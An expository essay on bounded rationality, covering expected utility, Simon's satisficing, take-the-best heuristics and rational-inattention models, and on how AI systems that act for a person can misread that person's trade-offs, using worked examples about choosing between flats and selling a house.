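# Bounded rationality and AI systems that must respect people's trade-offs

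## What it means to respect a person's trade-offs

Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by someone with limited information, time and computing capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the term in 1957 for his alternative to the all-knowing, perfectly calculating person of economic theory. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a system that books, buys or recommends on behalf of a person, called its principal, has to use that person's choices, ratings and instructions to work out what they want, and the person produces all of these with limited knowledge and time.

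Most tasks of this kind involve giving up some of one good to get more of another. A faster journey costs more money, and a cheaper phone has a worse camera. An AI system respects its principal's trade-offs if it exchanges one good for another only at rates the principal would accept. The principal may be unable to state those rates, and may never have settled on any.

### Options, outcomes and expected utility

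Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, is the benchmark from which accounts of bounded rationality depart. An option is something a person can choose, and an outcome is what happens after the choice. A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers more.

If the numbers assigned to options only have to show a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do, but then averaging them makes no sense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a gamble with an even chance of either of two options, numbered 2 and 4, averages 3. A second gamble, with options numbered 0 and 5, averages 2.5, so the first comes out ahead. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead.

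Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how far apart options are in a person's preferences. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the person a lottery with those two trips as prizes. If they like the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The expected utility of an uncertain option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

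Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences fit the rule "choose the highest expected utility" exactly when they meet conditions of ordering, continuity and independence. Ordering means that the person can rank any two options or judge them equally good, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as the middle one. Independence means that if a person prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of the same third option to both doesn't change that preference.

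The axioms of transitivity, continuity and completeness all have defenders and critics. Someone whose preferences violate transitivity by running in a circle could trade all the way around it, paying a little at one step, and end up with the original option and less money. Continuity seems absurd to people who say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, though most of them would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many philosophers doubt that reason requires completeness, the ability to compare every pair of options, because some values are hard to put on a common scale.

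The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100. People first choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 dollars on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many now take the larger prize. The two problems differ only in 66 tickets, which pay 2,400 dollars under both options in the first problem and nothing under both in the second, so independence requires the same preference in both problems. No assignment of utilities makes both popular choices maximise expected utility. Many people who choose this way stand by their choices on reflection, but an AI system that fitted expected utility to their behaviour would have to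 treat at least one of those choices as an error.

### A flat and a commute

A choice between two flats is a simpler example, without risk. Flat A costs 1,200 euros a month and has a 20-minute commute. Flat B costs 1,000 euros a month and has a 45-minute commute. The tenant would pay up to 10 euros more a month for each minute taken off the commute, which is their trade-off rate between money and time. Flat A's commute is 25 minutes shorter, which is worth 250 euros a month to the tenant. Its rent is 200 euros higher, so the tenant prefers flat A by 50 euros a month.

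The 10 euros is the tenant's trade-off rate, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, express this rate as a ratio, dividing the change in utility from a little more travel time by the change from a little more cost. The rate can vary. Among the Los Angeles motorists in their data, the weight on travel time rose with trip length up to 45 miles and then fell, perhaps because people who mind driving least move furthest out.

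Counting utility in euros makes it easy to include risk. Flat A scores minus 1,400 (the rent plus 200 for the commute) and flat B minus 1,450. Suppose there is an even chance that a new rail line will cut the commute from B to 25 minutes. With the line, B would score minus 1,250, so its expected utility is minus 1,350 and the tenant should take B.

Some choices can be made without a rate of exchange between objectives. The lecture slides *Making Decisions* compare five offices on commute, customer access, services, size and monthly cost. The Lombard office is as large as the Pierpoint office and better on everything else, so anyone who cares about these five things can rule out Pierpoint. Choosing among the remaining offices is harder. *Even swaps*, an article on a method for making trade-offs, attributes this difficulty to each objective having its own basis of comparison, such as a percentage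 for one and a verbal description for another.

In the flat example, the choice depends on whether the rate is above or below 8 euros, the extra rent divided by the minutes saved. Real rates fall on both sides of 8 euros. In *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023) estimated what Dutch travellers would pay to save an hour. If the commuting times in the example are one-way and the tenant travels on 20 days a month, one minute off the commute saves 40 minutes a month, and the Dutch figures convert as follows.

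| Commuter | Euros per hour | Euros a month per minute of commute | Preferred flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant in the example | 15.00 | 10.00 | A, by 50 euros |
| Dutch average, train | 12.05 | 8.03 | A, by 1 euro |
| Dutch average, all motorised land travel | 10.76 | 7.17 | B, by 21 euros |
| Dutch average, local public transport | 7.62 | 5.08 | B, by 73 euros |

An AI agent that used the national average would therefore rent this tenant the wrong flat.

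### From behaviour to wants

The obvious remedy is to learn the individual's own rate, but the system can't observe that rate directly. Suppose the tenant signed for flat A. If the tenant knew about both flats and made no mistake, the rate is at least 8 euros, but it could be 9 or 90. If the tenant never saw the listing for flat B, the system can't learn anything about the rate from the signature. Ratings of four stars for A and three for B give a rate only if the system already knows what a star is worth in euros. An instruction such as "somewhere cheap, not too far out" includes both goods but not how much of one the tenant would give up for the other.

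To infer what a person wants from their behaviour, the system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people's wants produce their behaviour. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that every method of learning a reward function (the numerical score that an AI system works to maximise) contains such a model. The simplest human model assumes that people always pick what they prefer. A less strict one assumes that they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when more is at stake. The probability of choosing A over B is then 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is A's utility minus B's and β is choice sharpness, or how strongly a difference in utility affects choices. Developers use the same formula when they train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learned score there too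 only approximates what people prefer, and that nobody observes the true reward.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose identical tenants facing these two flats choose A 73% of the time. A rate of 10 euros with a β of 0.02 fits these choices (d is then 50), but so does 12 euros with a β of 0.01, or 8.40 euros with a β of 0.1, because the choices determine only the product of β and d. Varying the rents would help, since choices should split evenly when the extra rent equals the value of the minutes saved, provided nothing else biases the choice, such as a tendency to pick the first flat listed. Xing shows that comparisons alone cannot in general separate what people value from how closely they looked and what they favour by default.

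The tenant may also not know their own trade-off yet, because someone who has never lived 45 minutes from work can only guess what it is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best, but there is no general guarantee of learning how much better it is, which a trade-off rate depends on.

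Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports directly or by choosing between hypothetical options. The Dutch figures come from stated preferences, collected in a survey in which more than 9,700 travellers chose between hypothetical trips. Small and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for a motorway near Los Angeles where drivers could pay a toll to use uncongested lanes. In their data, 522 people reported real trips and 81 answered hypothetical questions. The average value of time was considerably higher in the real choices.

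This does not mean that an AI system should trust behaviour over words. On real roads, tolls and delays tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which of them drivers are responding to. Hess, Daly and Borjesson (2020) note that researchers have estimated the value of travel time mostly from hypothetical choices for three decades, and that data on real journeys also have problems. For the flats, asking the tenant and watching the tenant could produce rates on opposite sides of 8 euros. The usual tie-breaker is the deliberative preference, the judgement a person would reach after taking in all the relevant information. Xing makes this preference the target of learning, although no system can observe it.

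### Simon's objection to economic man

"Economic man" is the traditional name for a person who meets the benchmark. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes this figure as having impressively full knowledge of the situation, stable and well-organised preferences, and the skill to calculate which course of action ranks highest. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in any choice of real complexity.

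The doubt went back to a trade-off that Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, where the two officials in charge seemed to agree on the programme's aims but argued constantly over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Under the rule in economics textbooks, they should have shifted spending until the last dollar did equal good in each. They could not, because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either, and because one official saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city and the other saw it as a place where adults helped children play.

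Simon proposed replacing economic man with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing power that people have. Such a person has to search for options, foresees their consequences poorly, and generally has no set of weights for comparing the different goods that a choice affects. One way to cope is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. The missing weights are the difficult part for designers of AI agents. If Simon is right that people lack them, the tenant's 10 euros may not exist until somebody asks for it, and a system that infers it from past choices may be estimating a value the tenant didn't have when making them.

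Other economists tried to save the benchmark. George Stigler treated search as one more cost, so that a rational tenant views flats until another viewing would cost more than it is likely to gain. Simon answered that the tenant would then have to estimate the costs and gains of further search, in a situation already too complicated to calculate. Milton Friedman argued that a theory needs only to predict well, so it is enough if people behave *as if* they maximised utility. Simon replied that such predictions hardly test the theory. Demand falls when prices rise under almost any rule of choice, because a higher price shrinks what people can afford, as Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory, had shown. Friedman's defence may suit the study of markets, but it does little for an AI agent with a single principal. Errors about many tenants may cancel out in a forecast of rents,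 but an individual tenant can still end up in the wrong flat.

### Three senses of rationality

Part of this dispute comes from people using the word "rational" in different senses. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people choose. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a choice. A prescriptive theory recommends what someone should do, given both the standard and that person's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but they neither describe how children add nor make a sensible lesson plan. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed the same gap between standard and advice in expected utility theory. Taken literally, the theory requires a person who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit first, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

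An AI assistant does descriptive, normative and prescriptive work, and can easily confuse the three. Its model of human behaviour is descriptive. Suppose that tenants who view flats on a quiet Sunday tend to underestimate the weekday commute. A system that predicts which flats will let quickly should include that tendency, but a system that chooses a flat for one of these tenants should not copy it. How the second system should advise a tenant who has little time before the lease is due is a prescriptive question, and "ride the bus at eight on Monday" may be a better answer than any calculation.

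Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, so a person's choices can fail to reflect their preferences. Others hold that a preference is a pattern of choice, so a choice cannot go against what the chooser prefers. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) similarly distinguish preferences from choices for economists. They write that choices reflect a person's true interests together with confusion, inattention and passivity.

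### Why a choice may mislead

If the tenant's rate is still 10 euros but they take flat B, a system that assumes people choose without error will conclude that the rate is below 8 and keep finding them cheap homes far from work. At least four things could have gone wrong.

The tenant may have lacked information, for instance because the listing gave the distance in kilometres but not the travel time. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts a whole pension into those shares may be misjudging the risk rather than seeking it.

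Or the tenant may have had all the information but been unable to process it. At the end of 2005, American savers could choose from 8,454 mutual funds. In workplace savings plans, every ten additional funds on the menu was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees who took part. Having more ways to invest a pension probably made few of the employees who stayed out want one less.

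A third possibility is that the tenant wants both the money and the time and has not decided between them, so the choice reflects whichever mattered more that day. A person's present and future wishes can also conflict. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who counts everything after today at half its value. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. In advance, the person halves both, and the task seems worth doing, by 3 to 2. When the day comes, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still halved, so the person puts the task off, by 4 to 3. The person's plans and actions reveal opposite preferences, and more observation will not settle which to respect.

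Finally, the pressure may have come from someone else, such as a letting agent who said another tenant would sign by noon. Marketing can have a similar effect. Fees differ about tenfold among funds that track the same American share index, and Beshears and colleagues attribute investors' willingness to pay the high ones partly to effective branding.

Behaviour alone seldom shows why someone kept a default. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, between 25% and 43% of new employees were in the pension plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86% and 96% were. Some employees may have meant to change the arrangement and kept putting it off. Others may have read the default as their employer's advice. A reminder with a deadline might help the first group, while the second would need to know whether anyone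 had chosen the default with them in mind.

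## Searching until an option is good enough

Simon's 1955 paper sets out, step by step, the procedure he called satisficing a year later. People who choose this way behave differently from people who compare every option, and an AI system can badly misread their behavior.

### The procedure step by step

The model separates the options open to a person from the smaller set they consider. A city may have 300 flats to let while a tenant knows of only six. Each option leads to one or more possible outcomes, and each outcome has a pay-off, the value the person places on it. Economic man can rank all the pay-offs. Simon reduced them to two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The aspiration level is the threshold above which a person counts an outcome as satisfactory.

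Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards anything over 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. The seller would still rather have 25,000 than 16,000, but Simon argued that the seller may never have both offers at once. If the seller must accept or refuse each offer before meeting the next buyer, sorting offers into acceptable and unacceptable is enough. Sorting offers this way can also be a fair approximation when money beyond some point adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

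The two-valued pay-off also reduces how much information the person needs. At first they have only a rough idea of where each option leads. They picture some satisfactory outcomes, pick an option that might lead to one, and investigate it until they know whether all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. If they are, the search can end, because nothing scores higher than 1. A tenant who wants to reach work within 45 minutes can check the timetable for one flat near a railway line and ignore the buses in the rest of the city.

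Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. A player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, works through the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal lines of play, and Simon had to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough estimate, and the reduction depends on the player recognising enough of the winning positions as won.

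If several options are satisfactory, the person takes the first one they find, so the search order determines the choice. If no option is satisfactory, the aspiration level falls, though a persistent person may keep it the same and consider more options instead. Simon suggested that, in general, the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options offered and tried to invent safer ones.

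### Selling a house in four days

In an appendix, Simon compared a seller who calculates the best acceptance price for each day with one who does less calculation. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to be any amount between 100,000 and 200,000 euros, and that a seller who has not sold by the fourth day must accept that day's offer.

Each day the seller should refuse any offer lower than what they can expect from waiting, so the acceptance prices are calculated backwards from the last day. On the last day the seller takes any offer, which brings 150 thousand on average, so the acceptance price for the third day is 150. Half of all offers beat 150, and those average 175. A seller who reaches the third day can therefore expect half of 175 plus half of 150, or 162.5, which is the acceptance price for the second day. An offer beats 162.5 with probability 0.375 and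 then averages 181.25. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect 0.375 × 181.25 + 0.625 × 162.5, or about 169.5, which is the acceptance price for the first day.

To work this out, the seller needs to know how likely each offer is on each remaining day. Simon's other seller needs to know only a price that is certain to find a buyer by the end, and each offer as it comes in. This seller starts with a high price and adjusts it until an offer meets it. The table compares these two sellers and two others who pick a price and keep it until the last day.

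| Seller | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average sale price (thousand euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculates the best prices | 169.5 | 162.5 | 150 | any offer | 174.2 |
| Holds out for 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | any offer | 173.5 |
| Starts at 190, drops by 10 a day | 190 | 180 | 170 | any offer | 169.3 |
| Holds out for 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 | any offer | 162.2 |

The seller who comes down by 10 a day gets about 3% less than the best possible average. Holding out for 160 brings in almost as much as the best possible average, but picking that number would take luck or experience. The calculating seller also faces a risk that the table leaves out. If offers really lie between 50 and 150 thousand, none will reach the calculated prices, so the seller will wait until the last day and get 100 on average, instead of the 124 that the correct prices would have brought. A seller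 who watched the offers would have had a reason to come down sooner.

Even the calculating seller can confuse an observer by refusing 165 on the first day and accepting 155 on the third. An AI system that didn't know about the deadline might conclude that the seller's preferences were inconsistent, or that the seller had stopped caring about money.

### The other blade of the scissors

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, shifted attention from the chooser to the environment in which it chooses. The paper describes a simple creature whose only goal is to eat. According to the summary in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise*, the creature can store a limited amount of energy and needs a minimum level to survive. It explores until it finds food, eats, and rests once its energy is above that level, so it never has to compare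 one heap of food with another.

Whether such a creature survives depends on where it lives. Suppose it wanders at random and can visit 50 places before it starves. If one place in ten has food, it will starve on about one trip in 200. If only one place in a hundred has food, the same rule will leave it starving on about 60% of trips. Simon later compared the abilities of the chooser and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

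People can also rearrange an environment so that a simple rule works. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) models a person choosing on something like an online platform. A tenant who filters a website for flats within 30 minutes of work, then sorts them by rent, can take the top result and know it is the cheapest of them. But sorting and filtering can express only preferences with a simple logical structure. The tenant who values each minute of commuting at 10 euros would need a website that sorts flats by rent plus ten times the commute in minutes.

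### Take-the-best

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a research programme on Simon's idea of the two blades. Its main concept, ecological rationality, means judging a heuristic, or rule of thumb, by how well it works in the environment where people use it. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested a heuristic called take-the-best on questions about which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

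A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one as the larger. A person who has heard of both goes through a list of cues, starting with the one that most reliably indicates the larger city. They stop at the first cue that they know applies to one city but don't know applies to the other, and pick the city they know it applies to. If no cue separates the cities, they guess.

A person using take-the-best to judge whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is larger checks cues in order of reliability. The first is whether a city is the national capital, and neither is. The second is whether it has hosted an exposition, which the person in this example doesn't know for either city. The third is whether it has a football team in the top league. Hamburg had one in the data and Heidelberg did not, so the person answers Hamburg and stops. Among all pairs of large German cities in which only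 one had a team, the city with the team was larger 87% of the time. The person never checks the other six cues, such as having a university, and no combination of them could have reversed the answer. In that sense take-the-best makes no trade-offs, and it violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognized different numbers of the 83 largest cities and knew different shares of the facts about them. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and adds them up, was right 65.7% of the time. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while regression used 20.

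The two methods were about equally accurate. When the simulated people knew every fact about the cities they recognised, regression was slightly ahead, by 69.4% to 69.1%. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had run the regression on the cities' populations, and learned shortly before publication that it does a little better on their ranks. More surprisingly, ignorance can help. American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones. Having heard of a city is a good sign that it is large, but this doesn't help someone who has heard of all of them.

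Stronger evidence came from tests on new cases. *Model complexity*, a teaching text, describes a contest that Jean Czerlinski and colleagues published in 1999, covering 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. On cases not used for fitting, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for a rule that weighted every cue equally and 68% for regression. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also cite a medical rule that used only three yes-or-no cues and divided heart attack patients into high and low risk more accurately than standard statistical methods with up to 19 variables.

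Ignoring information can improve predictions. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain this by two sources of error, bias and variance. A method has bias when it is too simple for its subject and so goes wrong in the same way whatever data it learns from. A flexible method has variance because it picks up accidents of the particular sample, so its predictions change from one sample to the next. Regression has to estimate a weight for every cue, whereas take-the-best only has to order the cues. When data are scarce, the reduction in variance can lower error by more than the added bias raises it.

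### What counts as an error

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the rival school, known as heuristics and biases. They agree that people use rules of thumb, but they judge the results by the laws of logic and probability. Gigerenzer (1997) recounts their best-known problem. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she was deeply concerned with discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the second. Tversky and Kahneman call this a fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

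The same reasoning can be used against ecological rationality. No environment contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, so success at guessing the size of cities doesn't justify the answer about Linda. A heuristic can serve people well most of the time and still lead them into predictable errors. The title of Gigerenzer's 1996 reply to Kahneman and Tversky, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, refers to the two complaints that run through his work. One is that consistency is too narrow a test of good reasoning, which also has to be fast and accurate in the real world. The other is that the heuristics-and-biases school names heuristics without specifying how they work.

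The schools disagree less about questions whose answers can be checked later, such as city sizes, because a rule that is right more often is better by either standard. A tenant's choice between flats has no such answer to check. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa dismissed the rule of choosing by the most important consideration alone as naively simple. Gigerenzer and Goldstein fairly object that Keeney and Raiffa never tested the rule, but their own contest tested guesses about facts, not preferences.

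A tenant whose rule is to always take the cheaper flat would accept an extra hour of commuting to save one euro a month. If the tenant is dismayed to learn this, the rule was a shortcut, and an AI system that adopted it as the tenant's preference would be copying a mistake. But the system has no grounds to overrule a tenant who stands by the rule, however odd the preference looks.

### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

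*Embodied Heuristics* argues that economists turned bounded rationality into optimisation under constraints, which was not what Simon meant. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, suggest that one possible reason economists were slow to take up Simon's approach is that counting search as a cost, as Stigler did, turns the problem back into ordinary maximisation.

Simon already considered this in his 1955 paper. If people could measure both the value of an option and the cost of finding it in money, there would be a best amount of persistence, and we could call one person's search more rational than another's. But Simon wrote that the person "does not in general know these costs". This matters in the house sale, where the calculating seller, who is exactly the searcher Stigler had in mind, did badly when the offers were not what the seller had assumed.

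Experiments can partly separate the two accounts. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) offered people sets of money prizes, each written as a string of additions and subtractions, so working out a prize's value took effort. The experiment also recorded how each person's provisional choice changed over time. Most people went through the options one at a time and stopped at the first prize above some level. With 40 options, the estimated level was about 15.50 dollars when each sum had three operations and 10.80 dollars when it had seven. A searcher who weighs the effort of continuing would also settle for less when the sums were harder. But with only 10 options, the level for the easier sums was about 9.50 dollars, and the theory of optimal search does not predict that a longer list raises the level. Simon's aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find,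 may fit this result better.

Other evidence is mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) describes a compromise by the economist Charles Manski, in which people's method of choosing depends on how much effort it takes to work out what they prefer. They take the first option if the effort is prohibitive, satisfice if it is moderate, and optimise if it is low. This idea is close to the theories in which attention takes effort.

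After a person stops searching, an economist can usually find some search cost that makes the stopping point optimal. This is of limited help to an AI system, which would have to estimate that cost from the same few choices it already uses to estimate the person's trade-off rate.

### What an observer gets wrong

Suppose the tenant with the 10-euro rate will accept any flat with a rent of at most 1,100 euros and a commute of at most 50 minutes. Simon allowed for a separate aspiration level like this for each good. The first flat that meets both limits is flat B from the earlier example, at 1,000 euros and 45 minutes, and the tenant signs the lease. The tenant never sees flat C, which costs 950 euros, has a 20-minute commute, and is listed two pages later on the same website.

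Flat C is both cheaper and closer than the flat the tenant chose. A system that assumes the tenant chose the best of all the flats can explain this choice only if the tenant would pay at least 2 euros a month for every *extra* minute of commuting. It will conclude that the tenant dislikes short commutes and will search even further out next time.

Allowing for random mistakes does not fix this. With a choice sharpness of 0.02, a tenant whose rate is 10 euros has about one chance in 400 of choosing B over C. If several tenants choose B, the system will rate it more probable that they enjoy commuting than that they all made the same unlikely mistake, when in fact they all started at the top of the same list. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) makes the related point that when someone searches at random until their resources run out, their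 choices look random to an observer even if they follow a fixed rule.

Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, notes that choices alone, however many, cannot test whether people satisfice. If a person always searches in the same order, satisficing and maximising predict the same choices. If the order can change, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because whatever the person chose may have been good enough and the first option they saw. A record of the search is more informative, because a satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at everything, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep searching.

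With a record like this, a system can include the search in its model of the person. In Sandorf and colleagues' model, the probability that a person chooses the third flat is the probability that the first two fell short of a threshold, multiplied by the probability that the third exceeded it. The researchers estimate the threshold together with the weights on each good. If they don't know the order in which people looked, they have to assume one, such as left to right across the page. In earlier work with this assumption, Sandorf and Campbell found that only a minority of people satisficed, but that allowing for them significantly changed the estimates of what people would gain or lose.

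The tenant's browsing record would show that flat C never appeared on the screen, so the system could leave it out of the comparison. But suppose the record also shows that the tenant rejected a flat at 1,150 euros with a 15-minute commute before coming to B. At 10 euros a minute, that flat was better than B by 150 euros a month, but the tenant turned it down because the rent was over the limit. A system that read this rejection as a trade-off would put the tenant's rate at no more than 5 euros a minute. The system would do better to show the tenant both flats' rents and travel times side by side before the tenant signs for B.

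## Choosing with limited attention and computation

Even with both flats side by side on the screen, the tenant has to read the details, picture the journey to work and weigh 200 euros against 25 minutes. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of economic work on the subject, quotes Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Several families of models now treat attention and thought as limited resources that a person uses as well as possible. These models bring back some of the optimising that Simon rejected, but they predict how often someone with given wants will choose each option. An AI system needs such predictions to infer people's wants from their choices.

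### The price of departing from a default

Suppose a tenant is choosing between flats. Before considering what they are worth, the tenant has some probability of taking each one, perhaps because of habit or the order of the listings. These probabilities form a default distribution, q, which represents the tenant's default tendency. By thinking, the tenant can move to a different distribution, p, but this takes more effort the further p is from q.

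The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), which is the sum over all options of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe a person with limited capacity as choosing p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(p‖q).

The first term is expected utility, and the second is the penalty for thinking. The parameter β is choice sharpness, so a high β means a small penalty for departing from the default.

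To solve the problem, define a candidate answer p*(a) = q(a)exp(βU(a))/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = (1/β)[log(p*(a)/q(a)) + log Z]. If we substitute this for U(a) in the objective, the terms containing q cancel, and what remains is (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*). Nothing the person does can change the first part. The second part is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. The best achievable choice probabilities are therefore

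p(a) ∝ q(a)exp(βU(a)).

The person starts from the default probability of each option and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the option's utility. When β is close to zero, the factors are all close to 1 and the person follows the default whatever the options' utilities. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, as long as its default probability is above zero.

If the default gives every option the same probability, q cancels and p(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Economists call this the logit rule, while AI researchers usually call it the Boltzmann rule because the same expression describes how molecules spread over energy levels. With two options it becomes the earlier formula, 1/(1 + e^(−βd)).

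With a β of 0.02 per euro and no default tendency, the tenant's 50-euro preference for flat A makes βd equal to 1. The odds of choosing A are then e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which is the 73% from the earlier example. If the default instead gives A only a 20% chance, the odds start at 1 to 4. The same factor of 2.72 raises them to 0.68 to 1, so the tenant chooses A only about 40% of the time, even though their preference for it is as strong as before.

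The next table shows why the tenant doesn't think harder. At this β, each unit of divergence costs 50 euros.

| Chance of choosing A | Gain over the default (euros) | Cost of departing from it (euros) | Net (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (the default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 20.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 30.0 | 41.6 | −11.6 |
| 100% | 40.0 | 80.5 | −40.5 |

An AI system that knew β but overlooked the default would interpret the 40% as a mild preference for B, worth about 19 euros a month. It would estimate the tenant's trade-off rate at 7.23 euros a minute instead of 10, and B is the better flat at any rate below 8. Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to an AI assistant's suggestions, with a default towards rejection that is stronger for bigger changes.

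### Rational inattention

So far we have taken q as given. The theory of rational inattention explains where it could come from. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modelled people as if everything they observe reached their actions through a communication channel of limited capacity, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. Even when facts are freely available, taking them in uses up capacity, so people have to choose what to learn.

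In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay apply this to a choice between separate options. The person begins with beliefs about what each option may be worth, decides what to find out, and then takes the option that looks best. Finding out takes attention, so the model subtracts from the person's expected payoff λ times the expected fall in their uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. Entropy is high when many possibilities are about equally likely and zero when the person is certain.

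A person who allocates attention optimally never uses it to learn a distinction that wouldn't change the choice. We can therefore describe the whole plan by the probability of taking each option in each possible situation. The fall in uncertainty then equals the average divergence of these probabilities from the person's overall frequency of taking each option. Within any one situation, this is the problem from the previous section with λ in place of 1/β and the overall frequencies in place of q, so the probability of an option is proportional to its overall frequency times exp(U/λ).

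The default tendency to choose an option must equal how often the person chooses it on average across the cases they considered possible, so it depends on what they believed before looking. Suppose λ is 50 euros, which corresponds to a β of 0.02. Before reading the listings, the tenant thinks there is a 36% chance that A is better by 50 euros and a 64% chance that B is better by 50. The best plan is to read just enough to choose A about 40% of the time when it is better and 8% of the time when it is worse. Overall, the tenant then chooses A 20% of the time, which matches the default tendency in the earlier example. If the tenant had thought A had less than a 27% chance of being better, the best plan would have been to take B without reading anything.

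A default that depends on beliefs and costs can change when an AI system presents the options differently. Suppose a clearer layout halves the cost of information. If the default, the overall frequency of choosing A, stayed at 20%, the tenant would choose A 65% of the time when it is better. But the lower cost also makes A worth considering more often, which raises the default to 32%, and the tenant chooses A about 78% of the time when it is better. A system that relied on the default measured with the old layout would therefore underestimate how often the tenant chooses A with the new one.

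Matějka and McKay show that the plain logit rule follows when the options look alike to the person in advance, which gave the rule a new justification. The psychologist Duncan Luce had derived it in 1959 by assuming that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Others had derived it by adding random noise to each option's utility. The noise has to follow one particular distribution, and Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why it should.

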